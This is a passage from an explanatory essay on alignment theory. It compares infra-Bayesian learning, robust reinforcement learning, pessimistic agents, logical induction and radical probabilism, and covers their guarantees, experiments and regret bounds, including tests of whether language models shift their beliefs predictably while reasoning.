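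Robust reinforcement learning is a more principled relative. A Markov decision process is a standard model in which an agent moves between states, with fixed probabilities for where each action leads. Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed in 2005 how to plan when those probabilities are known only to lie in some set. The agent chooses the policy that does best under the worst probabilities in the set. If a robot's wheels might slip on a ramp anywhere from 1% to 5% of the time, it plans for 5%. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the approaches are closely related. They say the two differ in how they represent uncertainty, and also because robust models usually assume an environment that doesn't react to the agent's policy.

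Robust planners and infra-Bayesian agents also define the worst case differently. Robust planners usually let the adversary choose separately for every state and action. That makes planning easy, because the agent can work backwards one step at a time and never has reason to change its plan. But it ignores any link between the adversary's choices. In the earlier example of Copy and Reverse, the same environment governs both sides of the coin. A planner that let the adversary pick Copy after heads and Reverse after tails would call heads on heads and tails on tails, with a guarantee of 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent calls tails both times and is guaranteed 0.5. So infra-Bayesianism can give a better guarantee than simple pessimism, at least in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Nobody has shown how often such links matter in the tasks that developers give to AI agents.

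Michael Cohen's pessimistic agents are closer to the concerns of alignment. In 2020, shortly before Appel and Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesianism, Cohen and Hutter described an idealized agent that updates its world-models by Bayes' rule. At each step, it keeps the most probable models that together make up a chosen share of its total belief, then picks the policy that does best in the worst case across those models. Raising the share makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent may also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human.

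Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. Because such an event has never happened, observations cannot rule out a model in which it would end all future reward, and a pessimistic enough agent keeps that model in its set. They also proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

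This result covers traps, but in exchange it assumes realizability. Cohen's agent is also just as far from a trained network, since no computer could run it. Wyeth saw Cohen's work as an example of pessimism carried over without the infra-Bayesian mathematics, and recalled Cohen mentioning infra-Bayesianism about once, apparently as a source of intuition. Cohen's work supports Wyeth's point that useful pessimism doesn't need the infra-Bayesian theorems, but not the broader complaint that we learn nothing from ideal agents.

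### The first implementation

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The theory's infinite sets need not be a practical obstacle in small problems. A set of scaled probability distributions, each paired with a constant, behaves like a solid with flat sides, and the worst case always lies at a corner. The program therefore stores only the corners, and the update rule never creates new ones.

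As a check, the researchers gave the program a single distribution, which left Murphy nothing to choose. On four problems with two levers, or "arms", its choices and regret exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

They then let an unknown mechanism reset the arms' reward probabilities before every step, keeping the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it falls 0.3 per step behind the better arm. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can fall 0.5 behind, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. But the comparison used Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues concede that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.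 An agent could achieve lower worst-case regret by randomizing than by always pulling the same arm. Pulling the second arm with probability 5/8 keeps the expected shortfall below 0.19 per step.

#### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

The version of Newcomb's problem in the experiments puts 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy a reads this policy. The expected reward is

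10 · [p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p).

Raising p increases the expected reward if 10(2a − 1) exceeds 1, which happens when the accuracy a is above 0.55. In simulations the agent took only the opaque box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, as it should. The same approach found the best policy in two related problems, including some cases where the agent has to randomize.

The program received the table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that calculated the expected payoff of each policy would have chosen the same way, without considering a worst case. An evidential agent also takes one box here, as Aryal and colleagues note. Kosoy herself has pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learners succeed in the original Newcomb problem when it is repeated, but fail in other games of the same family. The result confirms that the program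 handles policy-dependent rewards correctly, but gives little evidence of an advantage over trained systems.

#### A generous arm that may be a trap

The most informative experiment has two arms, one that gives a reward 70% of the time and one that gives it 30% of the time, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 70% arm also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, which lowers the reward by 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which but none to whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents need a prior for both. A greedy agent always takes the action that currently looks best, while one that uses Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true.

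| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
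| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. A pull of that arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, compared with 0.3 for the other arm, so each pull adds 9.6 to the regret. The median infra-Bayesian run therefore contains one pull of the trapped arm. The misled greedy Bayesian pulls it about 63 times in the median run. Its catastrophe rate is close to 63%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls, as expected if it keeps pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe occurs.

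In a mostly safe setting, the same caution loses a lot of reward. Each pull of the lower-reward arm loses 0.4, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose it 99 times out of 100. The agent learns which arm has the higher reward, but avoids it because it might be the trapped one, and so never collects the evidence that it is harmless. The greedy Bayesian had a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs. Even at the full loss of 1,000 each, these average 15 per run, which is less than half of the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret.

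The infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage over a greedy Bayesian only if the Bayesian gives the risky world a probability of about 4% or less. If that probability is r, the Bayesian values the generous arm at 0.7 − 10r and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the generous arm once r exceeds 4%. A Bayesian that started at even odds would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent in both settings, with the same losses in the safe one. The large difference in the table comes from a prior of 1% for something that is true 99% of the time. Designers do make errors of that size, and the infra-Bayesian agent avoids them because it needs no such prior. But it stays cautious, and takes the resulting losses in the safe setting, however good its designers' evidence for safety is.

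The experiment also doesn't test non-realizability, the problem that infra-Bayesianism was invented for. Both agents have the true world among their hypotheses, even though the Bayesian gives risky worlds a prior of only 1%. The Bayesian failed because it had a bad prior in a world with a trap. A test of non-realizability would put both agents in a world that none of their complete hypotheses describes, and give the infra-Bayesian agent a law that is still true of that world.

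The implementation is just as far from the systems the critics have in mind. It contains no neural network, and its problems have no states, so an action never changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. The program handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues say their regret bounds remain linear, which means the average loss per step need not shrink. The open problems they list include large hypothesis classes, continuous states, and function approximation, which would bring in neural networks. Work on multi-step decisions had begun. The experiments also include no robust reinforcement learner, so they cannot separate the benefit of infra-Bayesian updating from that of planning for the worst case.

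## What radical probabilism has given alignment research

The strongest mathematical result behind radical probabilism predates its 2020 revival in alignment. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), by five researchers at MIRI, gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them by further thought. Demski's 2020 posts treat it as the formal version of Jeffrey's outlook. The paper builds on the betting arguments of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti and on Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The researchers thank Demski for comments and use a framework he published in 2012, but they cite Jeffrey for a remark about old evidence, not for his theory of belief change. Their result is evidence that the outlook can be made precise, but the revival did not produce it.

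### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not computed the digit would more sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10%.

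Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and a price of 10 cents means the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 10 cents that day. A slow theorem prover outputs a few more proofs each day. The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. Each must run in polynomial time, meaning its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

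A trader exploits the market if its gains can grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed a fixed sum. Suppose the price of a share in 1 + 1 = 2 stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $5 by then and gains another 50 cents every day afterwards. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

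A trader can correct the prices without knowing which statements are true. If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and be sure of getting $1 back. Each trader needs to recognize only one kind of mistake, but the prices have to resist exploitation by all the traders together.

### Setting prices that no trader can beat

The orders depend on the prices, and the prices have to take account of the orders. This circularity is a problem for a statement such as "this statement costs less than 50 cents today". Traders profit by buying it at 40 cents, when it is true, and by selling it at 60 cents, when it is false. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another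 must do neither at some price in between.

For any such trader, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices at which the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit from any trade. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 2 to the power −n dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. The trader's total gain therefore stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

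There are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm merges them into one. It lists them all and scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than its budget. Trader k enters the merged trader once for every whole-dollar budget b, with weight 2 to the power −(k + b). With these weights, all the possible losses add up to no more than $2. If trader k gained G dollars on a budget of b, the merged trader would gain at least

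G / 2^(k + b) − 2.

But the prices keep the merged trader's gain below $1, so G is less than 3 · 2^(k + b), and no trader can gain without limit.

The limit can be high, though. For the tenth trader on the list, with a budget of $5, it is 3 × 2^15, or about $98,000.

### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every statement settles, because otherwise a trader could profit from its swings forever. The final prices obey the laws of probability, as do the final probabilities from an algorithm that Demski published in 2012. A reasoner can also easily end up certain of every provable statement, by giving each statement a probability of 0 and raising it to 1 when a proof arrives.

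The more valuable guarantee is that prices can become accurate before the proofs arrive. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run, with no general proof that its output is always one of these. For each input, the statement that the output is 0, 1 or 2 is quick to write down, though checking it could take centuries. A logical inductor's price on day n for the nth of these statements approaches $1. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying a share and waiting for the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones before he can prove them.

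If no efficient method can find a pattern, a logical inductor's probabilities approach the observed frequency. For distant digits of π that look random to every polynomial-time trader, its probability for "this digit is a 7" settles near 10% until it can compute the digit.

The method also works for observations, such as the bits of a webcam image. A logical inductor that received the tosses of the coin with doubling runs would eventually forecast them almost perfectly, because a short program can generate the sequence. A Bayesian with the Solomonoff prior would too, but no computer can calculate that prior, while one could in principle run logical induction.

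The inductor's calibration has limits even in the long run. Consider groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 statements and so on, where each group is all true or all false depending on an unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for statements in the next group, but after a billion true statements in a row, the inductor's record looks badly calibrated. The theorem allows for such cases. It guarantees that among statements the inductor prices near 80 cents, the share of true ones settles near 80% if it settles at all. If the share doesn't settle, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning to about 80%.

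Logical inductors also satisfy the expectation constraint from Jeffrey's betting argument, at least in the long run. For any sequence of statements that a program can write down efficiently, the inductor's current probability approaches the probability it expects, on average, to assign later. Jeffrey's theory allowed for agents that change their minds merely by thinking, and logical inductors are an explicit example.

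### Why it remains a theoretical model

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds each day's prices by trying one list of numbers after another, which takes far too long.

A better algorithm could not fully solve the problem of speed. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every level below 100%, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Anyone could then find out whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is still at or below any level after the deadline for that level. An unprovable statement would always fail this check, because its price settles below 100%. Since no program can decide in general what is provable, no program can calculate the deadlines.

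Logical induction also has no theory of how to choose actions, or even which question to think about next. Demski has sketched a decision rule in which the agent treats its utility as one more uncertain quantity and picks the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking it. In an online exchange with Kosoy, he argued informally that such an agent would eventually press the button from his earlier example if waiting brought no benefit. Kosoy replied that she would be interested to see a rigorous theorem.

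In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues suggested an experiment that would have brought the method closer to machine learning. Researchers would choose a narrow subject, use only simple, fast traders, find approximate prices by gradient descent, and then check whether the prices came to follow logical patterns. Demski later worked instead on how an AI system should learn from people.

### Feedback as evidence

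In November 2020 Demski published *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on how a system could learn what it ought to do when no source of feedback is entirely reliable. His main example is language. Children learn correct usage from speakers who make mistakes, and nobody has a complete rulebook. He wanted a system that treats all feedback as uncertain, reinterprets old feedback as it learns more, and accepts correction of its reasoning as well as its actions. The agenda contains requirements like these and a sketch of a design, but no theorem or experiment.

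*Complete Feedback*, a short note from 2024, expresses part of this in terms of logical induction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, trainers supply rewards and observations, and the system forms its other beliefs itself. Demski proposed that trainers should be able to add any trader to the market, which would let them influence any belief directly. For example, if a system had concluded that nobody reads its logs, a trainer could bet against that conclusion without staging an experience that refutes it.

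The proposal lacks a way to check judgments about values, which is where alignment most needs help. In a logical inductor, traders gain influence by being right, and the theorem prover eventually settles any provable or refutable statement, but no prover will ever settle whether a plan is acceptable. Traders could still profit from inconsistencies in the system's judgments, but a set of values can be consistent and bad. Somebody would also have to decide how much money each trainer starts with, which is the old problem of choosing how far to trust a reviewer.

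Demski returned to the subject in February 2025 with *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence*, which treats a forecast and a piece of evidence as the same kind of thing. LessWrong's index page for *Radical Probabilism* lists six posts, including this one, four from 2020 and one from 2021. The posts develop radical probabilism in essays, dialogue and a talk, and their main theorems come from logical induction and earlier philosophers.

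Developers found ways to train on fallible feedback without virtual evidence. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two short clips of behaviour a person would prefer. They assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, so one answer could shift the odds by at most 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Virtual evidence of 19 to 1 would have the same effect, but they got this limit from an ordinary model of human error. Demski has not yet shown how a training process would use virtual evidence where no such model exists.

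### Predictable changes of mind in language models

The expectation constraint is easier to apply to existing systems, because anyone can check whether a model's beliefs tend to move in a predictable direction. Two research groups have tested whether language models' beliefs are martingales, meaning that their average change is not predictable.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) studies how models pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. In its example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a headache drug trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model should give patient 51 and patient 100 the same chance of recovery if they received the same treatment. Making up results for the patients in between should not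 change its forecast on average, because those results are not new data.

In three experiments with simple artificial data, Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short runs of generated data, but in some settings the forecasts drifted over longer runs. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning is not Bayesian.

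The drift does not violate Jeffrey's constraint. A language model generates its output one piece at a time, so its current forecast for patient 100 is automatically the average of the forecasts it would make after generating patients 51 to 99. The models violated a further requirement, that the order of the patients should not matter. An agent that expected later patients to do better would show the same drift, and no bookmaker could be sure of profiting from bets with that agent.

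He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, ran a test that is closer to radical probabilism, because the models changed their minds by reasoning. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step in writing or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o read the output and scored the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line,

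change in belief = M · earlier belief + constant.

The slope M is the martingale score. If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 90% gains five percentage points more, on average, than one that starts at 40%. A positive score means that the model tends to move towards the view it already favoured. Each model answered with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to defend its first view, giving 18 combinations of model and instructions for each kind of question and style of reasoning.

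| Questions | Average score, step-by-step reasoning | Positive scores, step-by-step reasoning | Positive scores, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Disputed opinions | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The scores apply to a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long answer. Asking for critical thinking lowered the average score across all the tests only slightly, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. Debate seemed to help with forecasts, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, but not with the other questions.

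The score can be interpreted in terms of betting. Suppose a model gives two claims probabilities of 80% and 40%, then moves to 84% and 38% after reasoning. A trader sizes each bet by how far the claim starts from the two claims' average of 60%, so it buys 0.2 shares of the first and sells 0.2 shares of the second. After the reasoning, it reverses both trades and gains 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 cents. This profit is the numerator of M, so this simple trader makes money whenever the score is positive. A logical inductor must eventually defeat this kind of trader.

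Good reasoning can also produce a positive score if a model's first guesses are too cautious. If claims it rates at 70% are true 90% of the time, and claims it rates at 30% are true 10% of the time, good reasoning would push the high guesses up and the low ones down. Among the forecasts, though, higher scores went with worse accuracy. At a score of zero, the models did slightly better than answering 50% to every question, and at about 0.04 they did worse. That favours the explanation that the models were entrenching their first opinions. He and colleagues did not find this link between score and accuracy for the paper decisions, and they could not test for it on disputed opinions, which have no correct answers.

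Neither group derived its test from Jeffrey. Falck and colleagues rely on theorems by de Finetti and Joseph Doob, while He and colleagues take the property from the economists Christophe Chamley and Pooya Molavi. Both groups present this property as a mark of ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Yet an ideal Bayesian never changes its beliefs merely by thinking, so radical probabilism better explains why a reasoner may change its beliefs by thinking but should not do so predictably. He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective. If a developer did so, the constraint would affect training, but the credit would go mainly to statistics and economics.

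### Which research choices it changed

Demski's best defence of radical probabilism is that it changes what researchers try to model. In several formal models of alignment, an AI system learns a person's preferences by observing the person, and assumes that those preferences are a fixed function. Demski argued to Kosoy that such models should treat the human as a radical probabilist, because people revise their values by deliberating and endorse many of these revisions. On this view, a person's "true" values might be the limit of that deliberation, even if no program could calculate that limit outright. A system built on this assumption would have reason to keep learning about someone's values after it had worked out what they want today.

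Kosoy was not persuaded, and found it fairly easy to imagine that her own values are fixed. She suggested that philosophical deliberation might be partly a show put on for strategic reasons. She also asked why an agent should care about traders who could exploit its beliefs if nobody in its environment can make those trades. Demski accepted this as a weakness and said a formal link to practical success would be great. His main reply was that betting arguments have repeatedly led to properties that seem desirable on other grounds.

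She also thought her framework could already represent the kind of belief change he had in mind. In a proposal she calls Turing reinforcement learning, the agent can use a computer and treats the results as observations. To someone who saw only the agent's beliefs about the physical world, those beliefs would change for no visible reason, as in radical probabilism, but the agent would be applying the infra-Bayesian update rule throughout. Demski answered that a theory should also cover agents whose reasons for updating nobody can list. He suspected a broader theory could contain both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, perhaps as a market with a gap between buying and selling prices, but he did not know what form it would take.

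The research choices traceable to radical probabilism are therefore mostly Demski's. It led him to study fallible feedback and changing values, when he might otherwise have looked for a better prior or a fixed utility function. Kosoy took the problem of thinking agents seriously but kept her own method for it.

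## Whether infra-Bayesianism proves more than classical learning theory

Infra-Bayesianism promises guarantees for agents whose hypotheses are all incomplete, so it is fair to judge it by its theorems. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi checked how far those guarantees go beyond those of classical learning theory.

### Learning laws instead of environments

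The simplest case is a bandit, an environment in which each observation depends only on the action just taken, as with a row of slot machines. A classical hypothesis assigns each action a probability distribution over observations, while an infra-bandit assigns each action a credal set. For example, the set for action X might contain every distribution that gives observation 1 a probability between 17% and 31%, and the set for action Y every distribution that makes observations 2 and 3 equally likely. Each round, Murphy picks a distribution from the chosen action's set, and his pick may change between rounds. A policy's regret under a law is its worst-case expected loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy could ensure under that law.

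Every class of infra-bandits is learnable, and the proof is short. The agent usually plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, and it never stops trying the others, though it does so less and less often. Suppose the law limits the expected loss of action A to 0.4 and sets no limit for action B. Murphy could give B a loss of 0 for 1,000 rounds and 1 on every round after that. The agent will stay with B until B's average loss passes 0.4, which happens 667 rounds after the change. By then it has lost about 0.4 per round overall, which is roughly the most it could expect to lose by playing A. Murphy can mislead the agent about which action is better, but only by first giving it low losses that offset the later high ones.

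Kosoy proved a similar theorem for infra-POMDPs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the agent only partly observes the state. An infra-POMDP replaces the fixed probabilities for the next state with credal sets. The theorem covers laws that have finitely many states and are "communicating", a condition that excludes traps because it requires that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 whatever Murphy does.

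Matolcsi compares both theorems with classical ones that have matching conditions, and several of the supporting proofs are identical. Both theories fail in the same way on Hutter's heaven-and-hell example. If the infra-Bayesian theorems are an advance, it must be because of what they imply in an environment that none of the agent's hypotheses fully describes.

### A failure that classical guarantees allow

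Suppose an agent has two actions, X with a loss of 0 and Y with a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes. All its hypotheses are classical bandits. Its policy is to play Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and to play X forever after the first departure. If the observations are fair coin tosses, this policy plays Y only twice on average, and no bandit raises that average above 2.2. Its regret therefore vanishes under every hypothesis as the agent grows more patient, so by the classical definition the agent has learned its hypothesis class. But in an environment where the observations always follow the pattern, it loses 1 on every step.

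A broader class removes this example, because a two-state POMDP can produce the alternating sequence, but other examples remain. Matolcsi uses a sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. It begins 1110111001. A short computer program can generate it, but every finite-state POMDP gives a long stretch of it a vanishingly small probability. A pattern can thus be natural in the real world and nearly impossible under all the agent's hypotheses. A policy may therefore play Y throughout this sequence and still count as having learned every finite-state, communicating POMDP.

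A law that describes only part of the sequence can rule this failure out. Suppose the agent now loses 10 for each 1 it observes, on top of the loss from playing Y. Under one law, every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0, and Murphy chooses the rest. The square-free sequence obeys this law. Murphy has two main options against an agent that plays Y on the square-free sequence and X otherwise.

| What Murphy produces | Share of 1s | Loss per step from the 1s | Loss per step from playing Y | Total |
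|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 wherever the law allows it | 0.667 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| The square-free sequence | 0.608 | 6.08 | 1 | 7.08 |

An agent that always plays X never loses more than 6.67 per step under this law. The flawed agent can lose 7.08 per step, so its regret stays at about 0.41 however patient it is. A policy that learns a class containing this law therefore cannot have the flaw, even though the law leaves most of the sequence unexplained. Classical theory doesn't guarantee this for a class of finite-state POMDPs.

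However, the argument depends on the stakes. If each 1 carried a loss of 20, Murphy would give up 1.17 per step by producing the square-free sequence and gain only 1 from the agent's mistake, so this law would no longer exclude the flaw. A law that also sets every twenty-fifth bit to 0 would exclude it, because Murphy would give up only 0.64. The agent's laws therefore have to be more detailed when the unexplained part of the world matters more to it.

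Very coarse laws don't help. If all the agent's laws are infra-bandits and the agent loses 10 for each 1, it may still play Y on the alternating sequence. Any law that lets Murphy keep alternating for long also lets him produce almost nothing but 1s, which would hurt the agent more. Matolcsi thinks the framework's main hope is a class of laws small enough for the agent to represent but with a close enough law for every environment the agent is likely to meet. Whether such a class exists was an open question, and he was unsure how to state it precisely.

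He also admitted that the flawed policies are contrived and that a realistic training process might never select one. They still show that low regret on a broad class of environments does not always carry over to environments outside it.

Requiring the agent to follow the policy that is best on average under its prior excludes some of these flaws in both theories, but not all. Matolcsi imagines observations that spell out a message in Morse code, promising 1,000 turns of 0s if the agent plays Y until turn 1,000. When the promise fails, the agent receives an apology and a new promise of 10,000 turns. With a sufficiently strange prior, a Bayes-optimal agent keeps obeying for about 18% of its effective lifetime. An optimal infra-Bayesian agent can fall for the same trick, because it sees no reason for an unconstrained Murphy to send messages when he could simply produce more 1s.

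Classical prediction with a more natural prior can learn some patterns in sequences it cannot fully predict. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a normalized form of Solomonoff induction will learn that every second bit is 0, even if no program can compute the other bits. They left open whether it also learns that every second bit has an 80% probability of being 0. Their theorem weakens one of the standard motivations for infra-Bayesianism, although the result for an infra-Bayesian agent follows without a hard theorem, and such an agent can also use the pattern to choose actions. Matolcsi did not know whether an agent that acts on Solomonoff's prior would reliably learn to avoid Y.

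### Unexplained good luck

The infra-Bayesian guarantee also has a gap, because it is only as strong as the agent's best law. When the environment allows more reward than that law guarantees, the agent can forgo the extra reward and still satisfy its regret bound.

Matolcsi illustrates this with a story about a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand. It also expects an evil deity to control whatever its laws leave open, and rain and a stubbed toe fit that expectation. Then the sun comes out and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. Together these are worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand, so the deity can't be using them to trick it into touching the stove, and no law explains them. The guarantee no longer constrains what the agent will do, and it may touch the stove. Matolcsi called the story somewhat unfair, because the problem disappears if some law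 accounts for most of the good luck.

The best repair he had heard was to add laws of the form "the stove always burns, and everything else costs at most c on average". But the average must be taken over some period. If the period is fixed, a law might require at least 35 good observations in every 100, but a world whose runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer, like the coin with doubling runs, would break every such law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law has to refer to the discount factor γ, and then the class may stop being learnable. For example, a law could say that the stove burns at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. An agent with γ = 0.999 has an effective lifetime of about 1,000 steps and would need 500 burns to test this. A more patient agent would need proportionally more burns, so the test always takes half of the agent's effective lifetime.

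Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove to explore. She compared it to early chemists, who looked foolish to their neighbours but whose experiments led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring, and that it was strange for a guarantee about stoves to stop applying because of the weather. Kosoy agreed that the regret bound does not forbid touching the stove, but she expected a natural learning algorithm to touch it only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

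To close the gap, she then proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise enters the environment. An agent that wasted its luck would do worse under such noise. She soon withdrew the proposal, because two laws can both be true of the same world, one more specific than the other, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that the agent may sometimes have to touch the stove, because with a rich enough prior there is always some possible way that touching it would help. This is a reasonable defence of curiosity, but it leaves designers without a theorem that the agent will keep acting on what it has learned.

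Kosoy also thought it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable, for two reasons, though neither identifies such a prior. First, a version of the Solomonoff prior with bounded computing power almost qualifies, and fails only because of conjectured hardness results such as P ≠ NP. Second, simple deep learning algorithms can succeed in many different domains, and she suspected that a rich and tractable prior explains why.

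In the end Matolcsi judged infra-Bayesianism's provable guarantees "pretty weak", but better than those of classical learning theory. He doubted that theoretical work could determine which classes of laws are both detailed enough to be useful and realistic for an agent to hold.

### Rates for bandits

Learnability means only that regret vanishes eventually. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), studied how quickly it vanishes for bandits whose arms have fixed but unknown credal sets. On each round the agent picks an arm and Murphy picks a distribution from that arm's set. The benchmark is the highest expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew all the sets.

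Her algorithm builds on a standard method called upper confidence bound, which scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty and always plays the arm with the highest score. In a run of 10,000 rounds with rewards between −1 and 1, the bonus is about 0.61 for an arm the agent has tried 100 times and 0.12 for one it has tried 2,500 times. When the agent plays an arm with an optimistic score, either the arm is good or the agent learns something that lowers the score.

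The thesis covers classes of hypotheses with a linear structure. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(W · T).

Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the number of linear equations that define each credal set. s measures the angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the space of all distributions. R resembles a condition number, which measures how much small errors matter. The numbers of arms and outcomes do not appear in the bound, so it can be useful even when there are too many arms to try. The bound's growth in T matches the best possible rate for ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case.

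When there are only a few arms, though, the learnability of infra-bandits was already known from the older theory of adversarial bandits. In an adversarial bandit, an opponent can change the reward of every arm from round to round. Known algorithms still earn almost as much as the best single arm in hindsight, with a total regret of order √(KT) for K arms over T rounds. If a law guarantees that some arm gives an average reward of 0.6, that arm will have earned about 0.6 per round in hindsight, so the adversarial algorithm will earn almost that much without using any laws.

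Kosoy's thesis goes further than classical theory when there are many arms. The adversarial theory of linear bandits also covers infinitely many arms, but it requires the reward on each round to be a linear function of the arm. Kosoy requires this kind of regularity only of the credal sets, and Murphy, the adversary, can choose any distribution within them.

### Rates for sequential decisions

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), presented at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, later gave a much more general theory. Here an "action" can be a whole policy for an episode, and an "observation" can be everything that happens during the episode, so the theory includes a form of reinforcement learning. One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people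 around it, who may also react to how it has treated them. Several laws may be true of the same household, and an agent with low regret does about as well as the best guarantee any of them offers.

The theory adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. Roughly, the coefficient measures how much an agent may have to lose per round while its actions fail to separate hypotheses that are within a distance ε of its forecast. If it is small, the agent can always find a way of acting that either earns well or teaches it something. Appel and Kosoy had to change what counts as close. In their version, a law is close to the forecast if the law would nearly allow that forecast, even if it would also allow many very different ones. The total regret is then at most

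2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here dec(ε) is the coefficient, β limits the total inaccuracy of the agent's forecasts, α limits their total over-optimism, and δ is the chance that either limit fails.

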